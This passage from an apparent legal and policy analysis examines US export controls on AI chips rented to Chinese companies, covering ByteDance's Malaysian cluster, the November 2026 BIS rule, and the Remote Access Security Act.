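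This risk fell in May 2026, when BIS gave genuine data-centre operators the assurance that Crowell & Moring describe. It mentions operators but not tenants, though it would make little sense to let Aolani run a cluster and forbid its customers to use it. The assurance would not excuse a weapons project.

### What anyone knew about the Malaysian cluster

| Control | What someone had to know | Who had to know it | Public evidence for this cluster |
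|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, §§ 744.2–744.5 | The chips would help a covered weapons or nuclear project | The company shipping or transferring them | None apparent |
| Military intelligence, § 744.22 | The chips were at least partly for military intelligence in China or another listed country | The company shipping or transferring them | None apparent |
| Supercomputers, § 744.23(a)(1) | The chips would go into a supercomputer in a D:5 country or Macau | The company shipping or transferring them | None; the plan was to keep them in Malaysia |
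| US persons, § 744.6 | Their work might assist a weapons or military-intelligence purpose | The US person doing the work | None apparent |
| General Prohibition Ten | Someone had violated the EAR, or was about to, in connection with the chips | Anyone dealing in or using them, including ByteDance | No established violation; some legal questions about the shipment remain open |

The Korean news report *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times story that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. A supplier that read the press could hardly have ruled out that ByteDance would train models on the new racks. But it would still have lacked the other necessary fact, a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

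Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so ByteDance might train a model for consumers and later have to give it to the military. Critics could argue that this makes the purpose of any Chinese model uncertain. The security concern is serious, but a legal power to demand help does not by itself show a high probability that the state will use that power for a particular model. If it did, almost every rental to a Chinese company would already have needed a licence, and BIS would not have needed to write a new rule for data centres in November 2026.

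End-use controls are difficult to apply to AI chips partly because they suit equipment with a fairly definite purpose. A company that orders a machine for shaping missile parts usually has a use for it in mind. But a developer can train a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to do with it, and an army could adopt the same model that answers consumers' questions. There may therefore be no military purpose for anyone to know about when the chips ship.

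ByteDance is the company most likely to know what it would run on the Malaysian cluster and how it would keep within these limits, but it does not appear to have explained either publicly. Nvidia and Aivres could ask about its plans, but if ByteDance had misled them convincingly, they would not have known about a forbidden use, so the catch-all controls would not have required them to apply for a licence.

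### Megaspeed and the Blackwell rack in Shanghai

Diversion, unlike renting, means physically moving chips to a place or customer that the rules do not allow. Sending a B200 to China without a licence is illegal whatever the new owner uses it for, so BIS does not have to show a military purpose.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud that Alice Huang founded in 2023, faces suspicions about both. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, nearly twice the likely cost of ByteDance's cluster.

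*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports one suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. If Megaspeed did only that and was not secretly under Chinese control, its business resembled Aolani's and generally needed no licence before 19 November 2026.

The evidence from Shanghai concerns diversion. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reports that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack of Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month gave the rack's serial number. Another company,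 Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200s. Loan papers are weaker evidence than an inspection because a borrower can misdescribe its collateral. But a false entry would have been risky for Shuoyao, and the match with Gigabyte's records makes it unlikely that the rack was invented.

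The documents do not establish how the rack reached China or whether Megaspeed was involved. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Gigabyte declined to identify its first buyer and said it complied with the law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the company's dealings with Megaspeed routine. Bloomberg had reported that Nvidia reviewed where Megaspeed's chips were deployed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, but that does not mean it broke the law.

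If the rack is in Shanghai and nobody had a licence to send it there, whoever knowingly sent it broke US law, even if the rack's use is harmless. General Prohibition Ten would then apply to others who knew what had happened. A lender could violate it by financing the rack, and Gigabyte could violate it by repairing the rack. The reports do not show that either knew of a violation.

An auditor could check for diversion at ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia without knowing who the tenant was, by confirming that all 500 racks were still in the building. There is no public evidence that any of the racks went to China.

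## The November 2026 rule, applied to the Malaysian cluster

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who ships a new B200 rack to Malaysia for ByteDance to use has needed a licence, even if Aolani owns the rack. BIS made the change through an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. One part covers chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Another covers shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, whoever the tenant is. It is less clear how the rule can affect racks already running for ByteDance when it took effect.

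### When the rule appeared and who wrote it

BIS dated its press release 15 November 2026 and put the rule on public display the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A separate 30-day grace period covers some shipments that were already on their way.

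BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Who drafted the rule probably doesn't affect its validity. BIS issued the text under its own name as an amendment to its own regulations, and the contacts it lists for questions are BIS officials. The authorship could matter in practice, because BIS staff now have to explain terms and decide applications under a text that other people drafted. The rule also calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a recent executive order requires. Its "advanced SI semiconductors" are the same AI chips that BIS has controlled since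 2022.

### A licence for the chips, not for the rental

Renting out time on a chip still does not count as exporting the chip. However, the new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that they will go into a data centre that remotely provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. As under the older headquarters test, a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier view of remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

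The section covers nearly everything in a modern AI cluster. Morrison Foerster lists the chips in entry 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory sold separately), the computers in entry 4A090, servers that contain advanced chips but fall under other entries, and related software and technology. The list includes both Aolani's Blackwell racks and its older H100s.

Knowledge has the same meaning as in the older end-use controls, so being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. But under those controls, Nvidia or Aivres needed a licence only if it knew that ByteDance's work would serve weapons or military intelligence. Under the new rule, it is enough to know that the data centre will supply ByteDance and roughly how much. After the press coverage of March 2026, neither company could easily claim not to know that ByteDance was Aolani's tenant.

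The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. A large provider can no longer safely rely on BIS's 2009 advice that it need not ask about customers' nationality. A Chinese minority shareholder still does not make a customer a Chinese company, but BIS expects the provider to find out whether that shareholder actually controls the customer.

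### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

A B200 has a TPP of 36,000 to 40,000, depending on the version, so the threshold of 12,000,000 corresponds to 300 to 333 chips. Four GB200 racks, with 288 chips, are below the threshold, and five, with 360, are above it. At the $5 million per rack implied by the Journal's report, a data centre could let ByteDance use about $20 million of hardware before § 744.24 applied.

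All of the large Blackwell deals with Chinese users that have come to light are well above this.

| Cluster | Blackwell chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | about 2,300 | 83–92 million | about 7 to 8 |
| ByteDance in Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 | 83–92 million | about 7 to 8 |
| ByteDance in Indonesia (under discussion) | over 7,000 | at least 252–280 million | at least 21 to 23 |
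| ByteDance in Malaysia | about 36,000 | 1.3–1.44 billion | 108 to 120 |

Aolani's earlier H100 lease to ByteDance probably exceeds the threshold too. About 760 H100s reach 12,000,000 TPP. Aolani said in March that it was operating about $100 million of hardware. That would buy more than 1,400 chips even at the B200's price of nearly $70,000 each, and H100s should cost less. ByteDance would have exceeded the threshold by renting little more than half of Aolani's chips.

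BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". The threshold is low for training. The AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights at 10^26 training operations. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, 333 B200s would need more than ten years to train a model of that size, and the whole Malaysian cluster would need about five weeks. A few hundred B200s are more useful for adapting existing models, running experiments and answering users' questions, so the rule covers a good deal of ordinary commercial work as well as the training of the largest models.

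TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long someone uses them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 B200s for one day exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. One that rents 250 for three years does not, even though it gets more than 270 times as much computing done. If BIS applies the figure literally, the new control will cover large short leases but not small long ones.

It is also unclear whether a data centre must combine its Chinese customers' computing power. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies", which suggests a single count. If ByteDance and Tencent each rented three racks in the same building, each would have 216 chips, under the limit, but together they would have 432, over it. The word "aggregate" in the rule favours combining the customers' totals,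 and a cautious operator would do so until BIS says otherwise.

### Linked data centres

Computing power in linked data centres counts together towards the threshold, so an operator cannot stay below it merely by spreading a cluster over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so two sites can count as one even if they are in different countries.

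To keep all 36,000 B200s and avoid § 744.24, Aolani would have to divide them among 125 data centres with four racks each, none working with any other. ByteDance could not train one large model across them, because chips must constantly exchange data at high speed during training. It might still run inference at a few small sites, since each could serve its own users. ByteDance might also rent four racks from each of several neoclouds. Whether those sites were linked would then depend partly on how ByteDance connected them, and the neoclouds might not know how it had done so.

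### Later tenants, intermediaries and foreign-made servers

The order of purchase and lease matters much less under the new rule. If Aolani bought chips for the general market and rented them to ByteDance a year later, it would need a licence at the time of the lease. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to supplying a Chinese company above the threshold as a transfer within the country, even if the racks don't move. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, has to apply. Morrison Foerster note that this holds even for someone who had no part in the original sale. The rule would therefore bind a company that buys used racks from Aolani.

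The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it would apply to arrangements like Tencent's in Japan. If Aolani rented 500 racks to a Singapore reseller knowing that ByteDance would use them, it would need a licence, just as it would if it rented them to ByteDance directly. "For" presumably also covers a contractor that trains a model on ByteDance's behalf and hands over the result.

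The word "indirect" is harder to apply further down the chain. FriendliAI, the San Francisco company that Aolani agreed to supply in September, runs AI models for other businesses. If one of those businesses were Chinese, it would get some use of Aolani's chips, with two companies in between. A few queries a day would fall far short of 12,000,000 TPP, but a very large customer might reach it, and FriendliAI would know much more than Aolani about how much capacity that customer used.

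Manufacturers cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up a small enough share of its value, usually up to 25 per cent. Section 744.24 has no such threshold. Morrison Foerster call it a "see-through" provision, because a US-origin chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made machine. This probably makes little difference to a GB200 rack, because the GPUs account for much of its value. It could matter for something larger, such as a prefabricated data centre sold as one unit. B200s made in Taiwan come under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule instead.

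### Shipments to Malaysia and four other countries

The second control, based on destination, now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This control has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold and applies regardless of the tenant's nationality. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

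The draft list was apparently longer. According to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, The Information reported shortly before the release that it covered seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. Norway was not on the final list, so the second control does not apply to Nscale's site in Glomfjord. However, § 744.24 applies to data centres wherever they are, so Nscale would still need a licence for new racks there if it planned to supply ByteDance above the threshold.

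Companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries of American parents do not need the country licence to receive or use the chips. Stan says these exempt companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says the reporting falls to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which may be a supplier such as Nvidia. According to 황, the draft would have exempted American operators only if they blocked remote access from China and similar countries. The published rule achieves much the same result through its other control, § 744.24. An American cloud company can receive B200s in Johor without a country licence, but it needs a licence under § 744.24 if it will use them to supply ByteDance on a large scale.

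Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so it does not benefit from the exclusion. Having FriendliAI, a San Francisco company, as a tenant probably does not help either. The exclusion covers American end users, but under the EAR an end user has to receive the chips as well as use them, and FriendliAI would only use them remotely. This definition used to help Aolani rent to ByteDance without a licence, but it now makes it harder for Aolani to import chips for FriendliAI. BIS could interpret the exclusion more generously, and this would be a sensible subject for a public comment.

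A third part of the rule concerns chip factories and the companies that package finished chips. They must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways they can show this when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country that faces a licence requirement. This could affect a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and has it made abroad, but it does not affect Nvidia's sales to Aolani.

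### How BIS will judge an application

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. This is more favourable than the presumption of denial that would apply if ByteDance wanted to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

One reason to treat the two differently is that Aolani can disconnect a tenant. BIS could also attach conditions to a licence, perhaps modelled on those in its January 2026 rule on H200s for China, although it has not said it will.

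The advantage disappears if BIS decides the chips are really for ByteDance, because the older headquarters test would then apply too. An applicant who describes a long, exclusive lease with an option to buy would give BIS the evidence for applying the stricter policy.

### New chips for Aolani

The table shows how the two controls apply to racks that Aolani owns in Malaysia, assuming that ByteDance's share is above 12,000,000 TPP and that no grace period applies.

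| Racks | Licence for shipment to Malaysia? | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| New racks for ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| New racks for a customer from outside China, at a separate site | Yes | No |
| New racks for a customer from outside China, at ByteDance's site | Yes | Yes, on a literal reading |
| New racks only for TikTok's recommendations | Yes | Apparently not |
| Racks already in Malaysia, first rented to ByteDance after 19 November | Not for the earlier shipment | Yes, because their use changes |
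| Racks already running for ByteDance before 19 November | No new shipment | BIS demands one by 17 February 2027 |

The third row follows from the rule's wording. BIS requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies a Chinese company above the threshold, and does not limit this to the chips that the Chinese company will use. If Aolani put ten new racks for FriendliAI into the same hall as ByteDance's 500, those racks would also be going to such a data centre. BIS may not have intended this. But Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese companies from the rest, which makes sense if one large Chinese tenant can bring a whole group of sites under the rule.

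The Blackwell Ultra chips due in Malaysia in early 2027 under Aolani's September agreement with Nvidia now need a licence, whoever rents them. The Philippines is not one of the five listed countries, so the chips for the site there can go without a licence if they will not supply Chinese companies above the threshold and Aolani does not link the site to ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. Fewer Blackwell Ultras than B200s would cross the threshold, because each chip is counted at its highest TPP and the Blackwell Ultra is faster at 4-bit work.

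Aolani could respond by putting more of its growth into the Philippines, though this is risky because the Secretary of Commerce can extend the list. Its plans for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia are more exposed, because every chip installed there would need a licence unless it went to an American company. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant, who expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble securing funding.

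황 cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad. ByteDance could not have avoided the licence for new racks by signing a lease just before the rule appeared, because the 90-day period covers only data centres that were already providing the computing power. A signed contract for racks still in a factory does not qualify. Only racks already on their way could have arrived under the old rules, if they met the grace period's conditions.

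### Racks already running for ByteDance

Nobody has confirmed that the 36,000-chip cluster was finished. But ByteDance had been renting H100s from Aolani since February 2025, and some of the Blackwell racks may have been in use by November 2026. Under § 744.24(b)(3), a data centre that was supplying a Chinese company above the threshold before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

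It is unclear what such a licence would authorise. BIS grants licences for exports, reexports and transfers. If Aolani received its racks in the summer and has rented them to ByteDance ever since, the racks do not move on 17 February 2027, and neither the end user nor the end use changes. Aolani would keep selling a service that BIS had treated as outside the EAR since 2009. The change-of-use provision does not fit either, because it covers data centres that start to supply a Chinese company later.

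BIS could argue that the duty to obtain a licence is now part of the regulations, so ignoring it is a violation, and the threatened export restrictions would add to the usual penalties. But a regulation cannot exceed the authority granted by its statute. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the movement and transfer of items and over some activities of US persons. Aolani is a Singapore company and probably not a US person, so it would have a respectable defence against a fine merely for keeping an existing tenant connected. The unusual wording of the threat may mean that the drafters saw this difficulty.

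The phrase has much more force as a warning about future supplies. BIS could refuse Aolani's applications for new chips in Malaysia or leave them undecided. It could write to Nvidia and require a licence for everything Aolani orders, including chips for the Philippines. It could also put Aolani on the Entity List if it concluded that the company was acting against US security interests. BIS has wide discretion in these decisions and would not need to prove that continuing the rental was illegal. Aolani plans to multiply its capacity with Nvidia's help, so losing access to new chips would probably be worse for it than a fine.

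Aolani also needs supplies to keep the existing racks running. Some of the cluster's 36,000 GPUs will fail in an ordinary week. A replacement GPU shipped from abroad is a new export or reexport, so Nvidia or Aivres would need a licence under § 744.24 if it knew that the part was for a data centre supplying ByteDance. It would also need a country licence for Malaysia. The 90-day period covers existing services but does not clearly cover new parts. Some software that Nvidia supplies with the machines may be controlled too. Even if ByteDance could lawfully keep using the racks after 17 February, the cluster would slowly shrink without replacements.

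After February, Aolani could cite the assurance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave existing data-centre operators in May, but it offers little protection. It applied only "until further notice", and only to operators that otherwise complied with the EAR. The new rule arguably counts as that notice, and BIS could say that an operator who ignored the deadline was not complying.

Aolani has to obtain the licence by 17 February, not just apply for it. The EAR generally allow BIS and the other departments it consults up to 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. A difficult application can take longer because the time BIS spends waiting for information doesn't count towards the limit. Even an application filed on 19 November could be pending at the deadline. BIS might tolerate services that continue while it considers an application, but its summary contains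 no assurance of this.

Without a licence, Aolani could cut ByteDance back to four racks per site, a reduction of more than 99 per cent for a finished cluster. It could look for tenants from outside China. Renting the existing racks to them would not need a licence under § 744.24, but Aolani would have to find customers for a very large amount of capacity at short notice. Or it could keep ByteDance and accept the threat to its future supplies. That might be tempting if the lease paid well enough and Aolani had given up on expansion, though its plans suggest it has not.

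### Chips that only recommend videos

Section 744.24 has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online retailers and social media companies. A recommender system predicts what each user is likely to watch or buy and ranks the options. TikTok's feed is a well-known example. BIS says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the models it wants to restrict.

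If ByteDance used Aolani's existing racks only to choose videos for TikTok users, the exception would probably cover them, even at 120 times the threshold. Aolani would then have a strong case that it did not need a licence by 17 February, although Morrison Foerster treats the relation between the exception and the 90-day demand as needing discussion. Aolani would still need a country licence to import new racks, because BIS attached the exception to the data-centre control and not to the control on shipments to Malaysia. The exception would not help ByteDance buy its own chips either, because the headquarters test has no exemption for recommendations.

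ByteDance reportedly planned to use the Malaysian cluster for AI research and AI services for customers, which do not fit the exception well. A chatbot such as Dola and a video generator such as Seedance do not rank videos for a feed. Both are much closer to the general-purpose models that BIS has in mind, even if ByteDance offers them to the same people who use TikTok.

Mixed use is the hardest case. If ByteDance used 490 racks for recommendations and ten to train a language model, those ten racks would have 720 chips and a TPP of 26 to 29 million, more than twice the threshold. If BIS counts only the work outside the exception, ByteDance could use at most four racks for that work. The categories may also overlap, because companies can use large language models to describe videos and improve recommendations. A model trained for that purpose might have many other uses.

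Aolani would have to rely largely on what ByteDance told it about how it used the chips. The same B200 can rank videos in the evening and train another model overnight. Aolani could forbid training in the contract and monitor power use and network traffic, which may differ between the two kinds of work, but it could not be certain without looking at ByteDance's programs. If ByteDance switched the racks to training and Aolani learned of it, the change-of-use provision would require Aolani to get a licence. If ByteDance hid the switch, Aolani would lack the knowledge that triggers this requirement, provided that it had made a real effort to check.

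### The first two weeks under the rule

Malaysia has supported the rule without adopting it as its own law. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysian data-centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS has said that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the US export control system.

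On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Mustaffa reports that US officials cited a significant risk that the three listed under Malaysia were involved in diverting advanced hardware. The Malaysian trade ministry then had the country's investment authority tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease space to them or provide services to them. BIS listed them for suspected diversion, so this is not a precedent for punishing a company that merely rents to a Chinese tenant, but it does indicate what "export restrictions" could involve for Aolani. A listing would cut Aolani off from American suppliers, and if Malaysia responded the same way, it could lose its data centre space too.

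ByteDance's exposure in Malaysia goes beyond Aolani. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, raised about $3.67 billion in October to expand in Johor. Reuters found that a single customer provided 69 per cent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and estimated that this customer was ByteDance. DayOne may be only a landlord for some of that capacity, with other companies owning the chips. It would still lose business if those companies could not get licences and needed less space.

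As of early December 2026, BIS did not appear to have amended the rule or published guidance on how to count TPP, what qualifies as a recommender system or what happens to pending applications. Neither Aolani nor ByteDance appears to have said publicly what it would do about the cluster. No licence for the cluster is public, but BIS generally keeps applications confidential, so Aolani may already have applied.

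## Should renting be controlled?

The United States restricts AI chips to limit China's computing power. The argument for the November 2026 rule is that a tenant gets the same computing power as an owner, so controlling sales but not rentals defeats that purpose. Opponents usually accept that a rented chip computes as well as an owned one, but they object that a chip in Malaysia stays out of China's possession, that renting it out earns money for American companies, and that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Meanwhile, Congress has been debating whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rentals at all.

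### Computing power as the thing to control

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the danger as foreign actors "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against American interests. On that view, it matters little who owns the chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies trying to get around controls on chip shipments.

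US policy has not pursued this aim consistently. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licences for H200s going to China. Measured by TPP, the 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia equal 82,000 to 91,000 H200s. If BIS let ByteDance buy that many for a data centre near Beijing, the company would have as much raw computing power as the Malaysian lease offered, and nobody could take it back. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly complains that H200 sales give China more high-end chips for developing frontier models. If the US government is willing to license such sales, it cannot easily argue that every large rental is too dangerous.

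It can still argue that BIS should review each rental, as the agency now does with H200 sales to China. The inconsistency is a good argument against banning rentals, but not against requiring licenses for them.

### What Chinese developers do with rented chips

Training on a rented chip produces the same model as training on an owned one. ByteDance's engineers would use the same software and could copy the finished weights to Beijing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. That connects Alibaba with a particular site but does not establish that the chips were used for training,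 since they may have been used to answer users' questions. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba appears to have said publicly which of its models it trained abroad.

Renting chips is less suitable for secret work than owning them. A foreign owner can see who is logged in and how hard the machines are running, and may be able to find out what is on them. The owner also has reason to cooperate with US authorities. China's armed forces would therefore take a risk by running weapons simulations on Aolani's machines. They could more safely adapt a copy of a commercial model on machines in China after ByteDance had finished it. Renting is still a good way to develop the general-purpose models that BIS wants to restrict.

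### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The case for control depends partly on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank that supports regulating rentals, cites reports that they could be renting chips with the combined computing power of 670,000 Nvidia H100s. IAPS calculates that this would increase China's access to advanced AI computing power in 2026 by about 60 per cent, on top of the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s from other sources.

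IAPS takes the figure from a single article in *The Substrate*. Deals reported in newspapers provide a partial check. The Malaysian cluster would account for 82,000 to 91,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the estimate. Adding ByteDance's clusters in Norway and Indonesia, INF Tech's in Jakarta and all of Datasection's Blackwell chips in Japan brings the total to at most about 160,000, less than a quarter of the estimate. Some of those chips were only planned.

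The rest would have to come from older H100 rentals, Megaspeed and other neoclouds, American cloud companies, or unreported leases. That is plausible, because such deals often become public only through leaks or loan documents, but the true number could be well below 670,000. Even 160,000 would add about 14 per cent to what China has from other sources.

### Cutting off a tenant

Probably the best reason to treat renting more leniently than buying is that Aolani can disconnect ByteDance, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a cluster that ByteDance owns in China. But disconnection only stops future work and does not recover a model whose weights ByteDance has already copied. The whole Malaysian cluster could finish a very large training run in about five weeks, so the United States would have to notice the run and persuade Aolani, a Singapore company, to stop it within that time.

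Before November 2026, BIS also had no routine way to order a cloud provider to disconnect a tenant. It could have threatened to put Aolani on the Entity List, or used an end-use control if it had evidence of a weapons project. A licence can set conditions on access from the start, such as requiring Aolani to keep records and to disconnect a tenant when BIS asks. A ban would leave no access to cut off, so anyone who values the ability to cut ByteDance off should prefer licensed rentals to either a ban or unregulated rentals.

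### Money for American suppliers

Nvidia argued in March 2026 that overseas clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. That amount is plausible, since B200 racks equivalent to 670,000 H100s would cost $18 billion to $20 billion at the price implied by the Malaysian deal. Server makers and other suppliers would receive part of that, but Nvidia also takes a share of the rent from some neoclouds.

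How much of this money a ban would cost depends on whether other customers want the chips. When BIS made H200 sales possible in January, it required exporters to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, which suggests that officials expected supplies to be tight. If Nvidia can sell every B200 it can get made, losing Chinese renters would cost it little. The loss would be much larger if demand slumped.

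A broader worry is that export controls hold back American AI. *AI Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, says an earlier version of RASA would probably slow adversaries' military and AI development but also limit innovation in the United States. The forum judged that bill together with another that would have let BIS control exports of AI systems, so only part of its warning concerns renting.

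### Whether a ban helps Chinese chipmakers

Before the rule appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose. According to TechSpot, Huang argued that American companies competing abroad would help counter Chinese rivals. This works partly through software. Developers who rent Nvidia chips write programs for them, which makes switching expensive. If they have to move to chips from a Chinese company such as Huawei, they will help improve the software for those chips, and their orders will help pay for better chips.

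ByteDance's plan to move part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese alternatives is some evidence of this. Suppliers in other countries could not easily meet the demand, because US rules cover almost every advanced AI chip, whoever designs it.

The same evidence also supports controlling rentals. In March 2026 ByteDance arranged to rent 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia when it could have spent the money on Chinese ones, presumably because it found those slower, scarcer or harder to use. As long as that is true, making ByteDance switch to Chinese chips slows it down, which is what the controls are for. The risk to the United States is that Chinese chipmakers will later use the extra orders to catch up. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive will accept that risk more readily than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

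A ban on renting could also make smuggling more profitable. But DeepSeek reportedly trained on smuggled Blackwell chips while renting such chips was legal, so a legal alternative did not prevent smuggling.

### Identifying the tenant

A control on renting depends on chip owners knowing who their customers are. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that RASA would require checks like the "know your customer" rules for banks. These checks would be expensive for a cloud company with thousands of small customers, who could easily evade them by giving a false name.

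Large clusters are easier to control. The November rule applies only above 12,000,000 TPP, or about $20 million of Blackwell hardware, and few customers rent that much from one provider. Nscale could hardly have overlooked a tenant that supplied 73 per cent of its revenue. Finding out who is behind the tenant may be harder, as with ByteDance's subsidiary in Norway and Tencent's intermediary in Japan, and a determined company can put more firms between itself and the provider. But an unknown firm that wants thousands of GPUs is suspicious, and a lender who finances them will want to know who will pay the rent.

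Some Chinese companies will still evade the controls, especially if they spread small rentals over many providers, but they will struggle to train the largest models that way. The difficulty of identifying tenants is therefore a stronger argument for setting a high threshold than for leaving clusters like Aolani's unregulated.

### Whether BIS may regulate a rental

To control renting, BIS would need legal authority as well as a convincing policy argument. The law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. BIS had maintained since 2009 that selling computing time is none of these. To require a licence for the rental itself, BIS would need either a new interpretation of the act, which a court might reject, or a new law.

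The November rule mostly avoids this difficulty because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the part aimed at Chinese tenants is an end-use control on the hardware. Few would dispute that BIS can control chip shipments.

Controlling hardware also has a practical advantage. Rental contracts are private and numerous, but a neocloud cannot offer a large Blackwell cluster without chips from Nvidia. BIS can put pressure on that one supplier much more easily than it can inspect contracts between a Singapore company and its tenants. But this pressure mainly affects future deliveries, and chips can keep working for years after they arrive.

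### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give BIS power over the rental itself. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, is sponsored by two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

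Freshfields explains that either text would give BIS the authority to control remote access, and BIS would then have to write regulations deciding which items, countries and uses to cover. Neither text would itself forbid ByteDance to rent anything. The House text would let BIS regulate a foreign person's network access to any item subject to US jurisdiction when the person and the item are in different places. The definition requires at least negligence about whether the remote access is happening, so inattention would not excuse an owner.

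The Senate text is narrower. IAPS reports that it covers only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology. It applies only if the user is connected with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Hong Kong or Macau and gets access through a "cloud infrastructure service". The bill equates this with infrastructure as a service, which means renting basic computing resources on which the customer installs and runs its own software.

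| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS controls | Remote access, if BIS writes regulations | Remote access, if BIS writes regulations | Shipment and transfer of hardware |
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips and related items |
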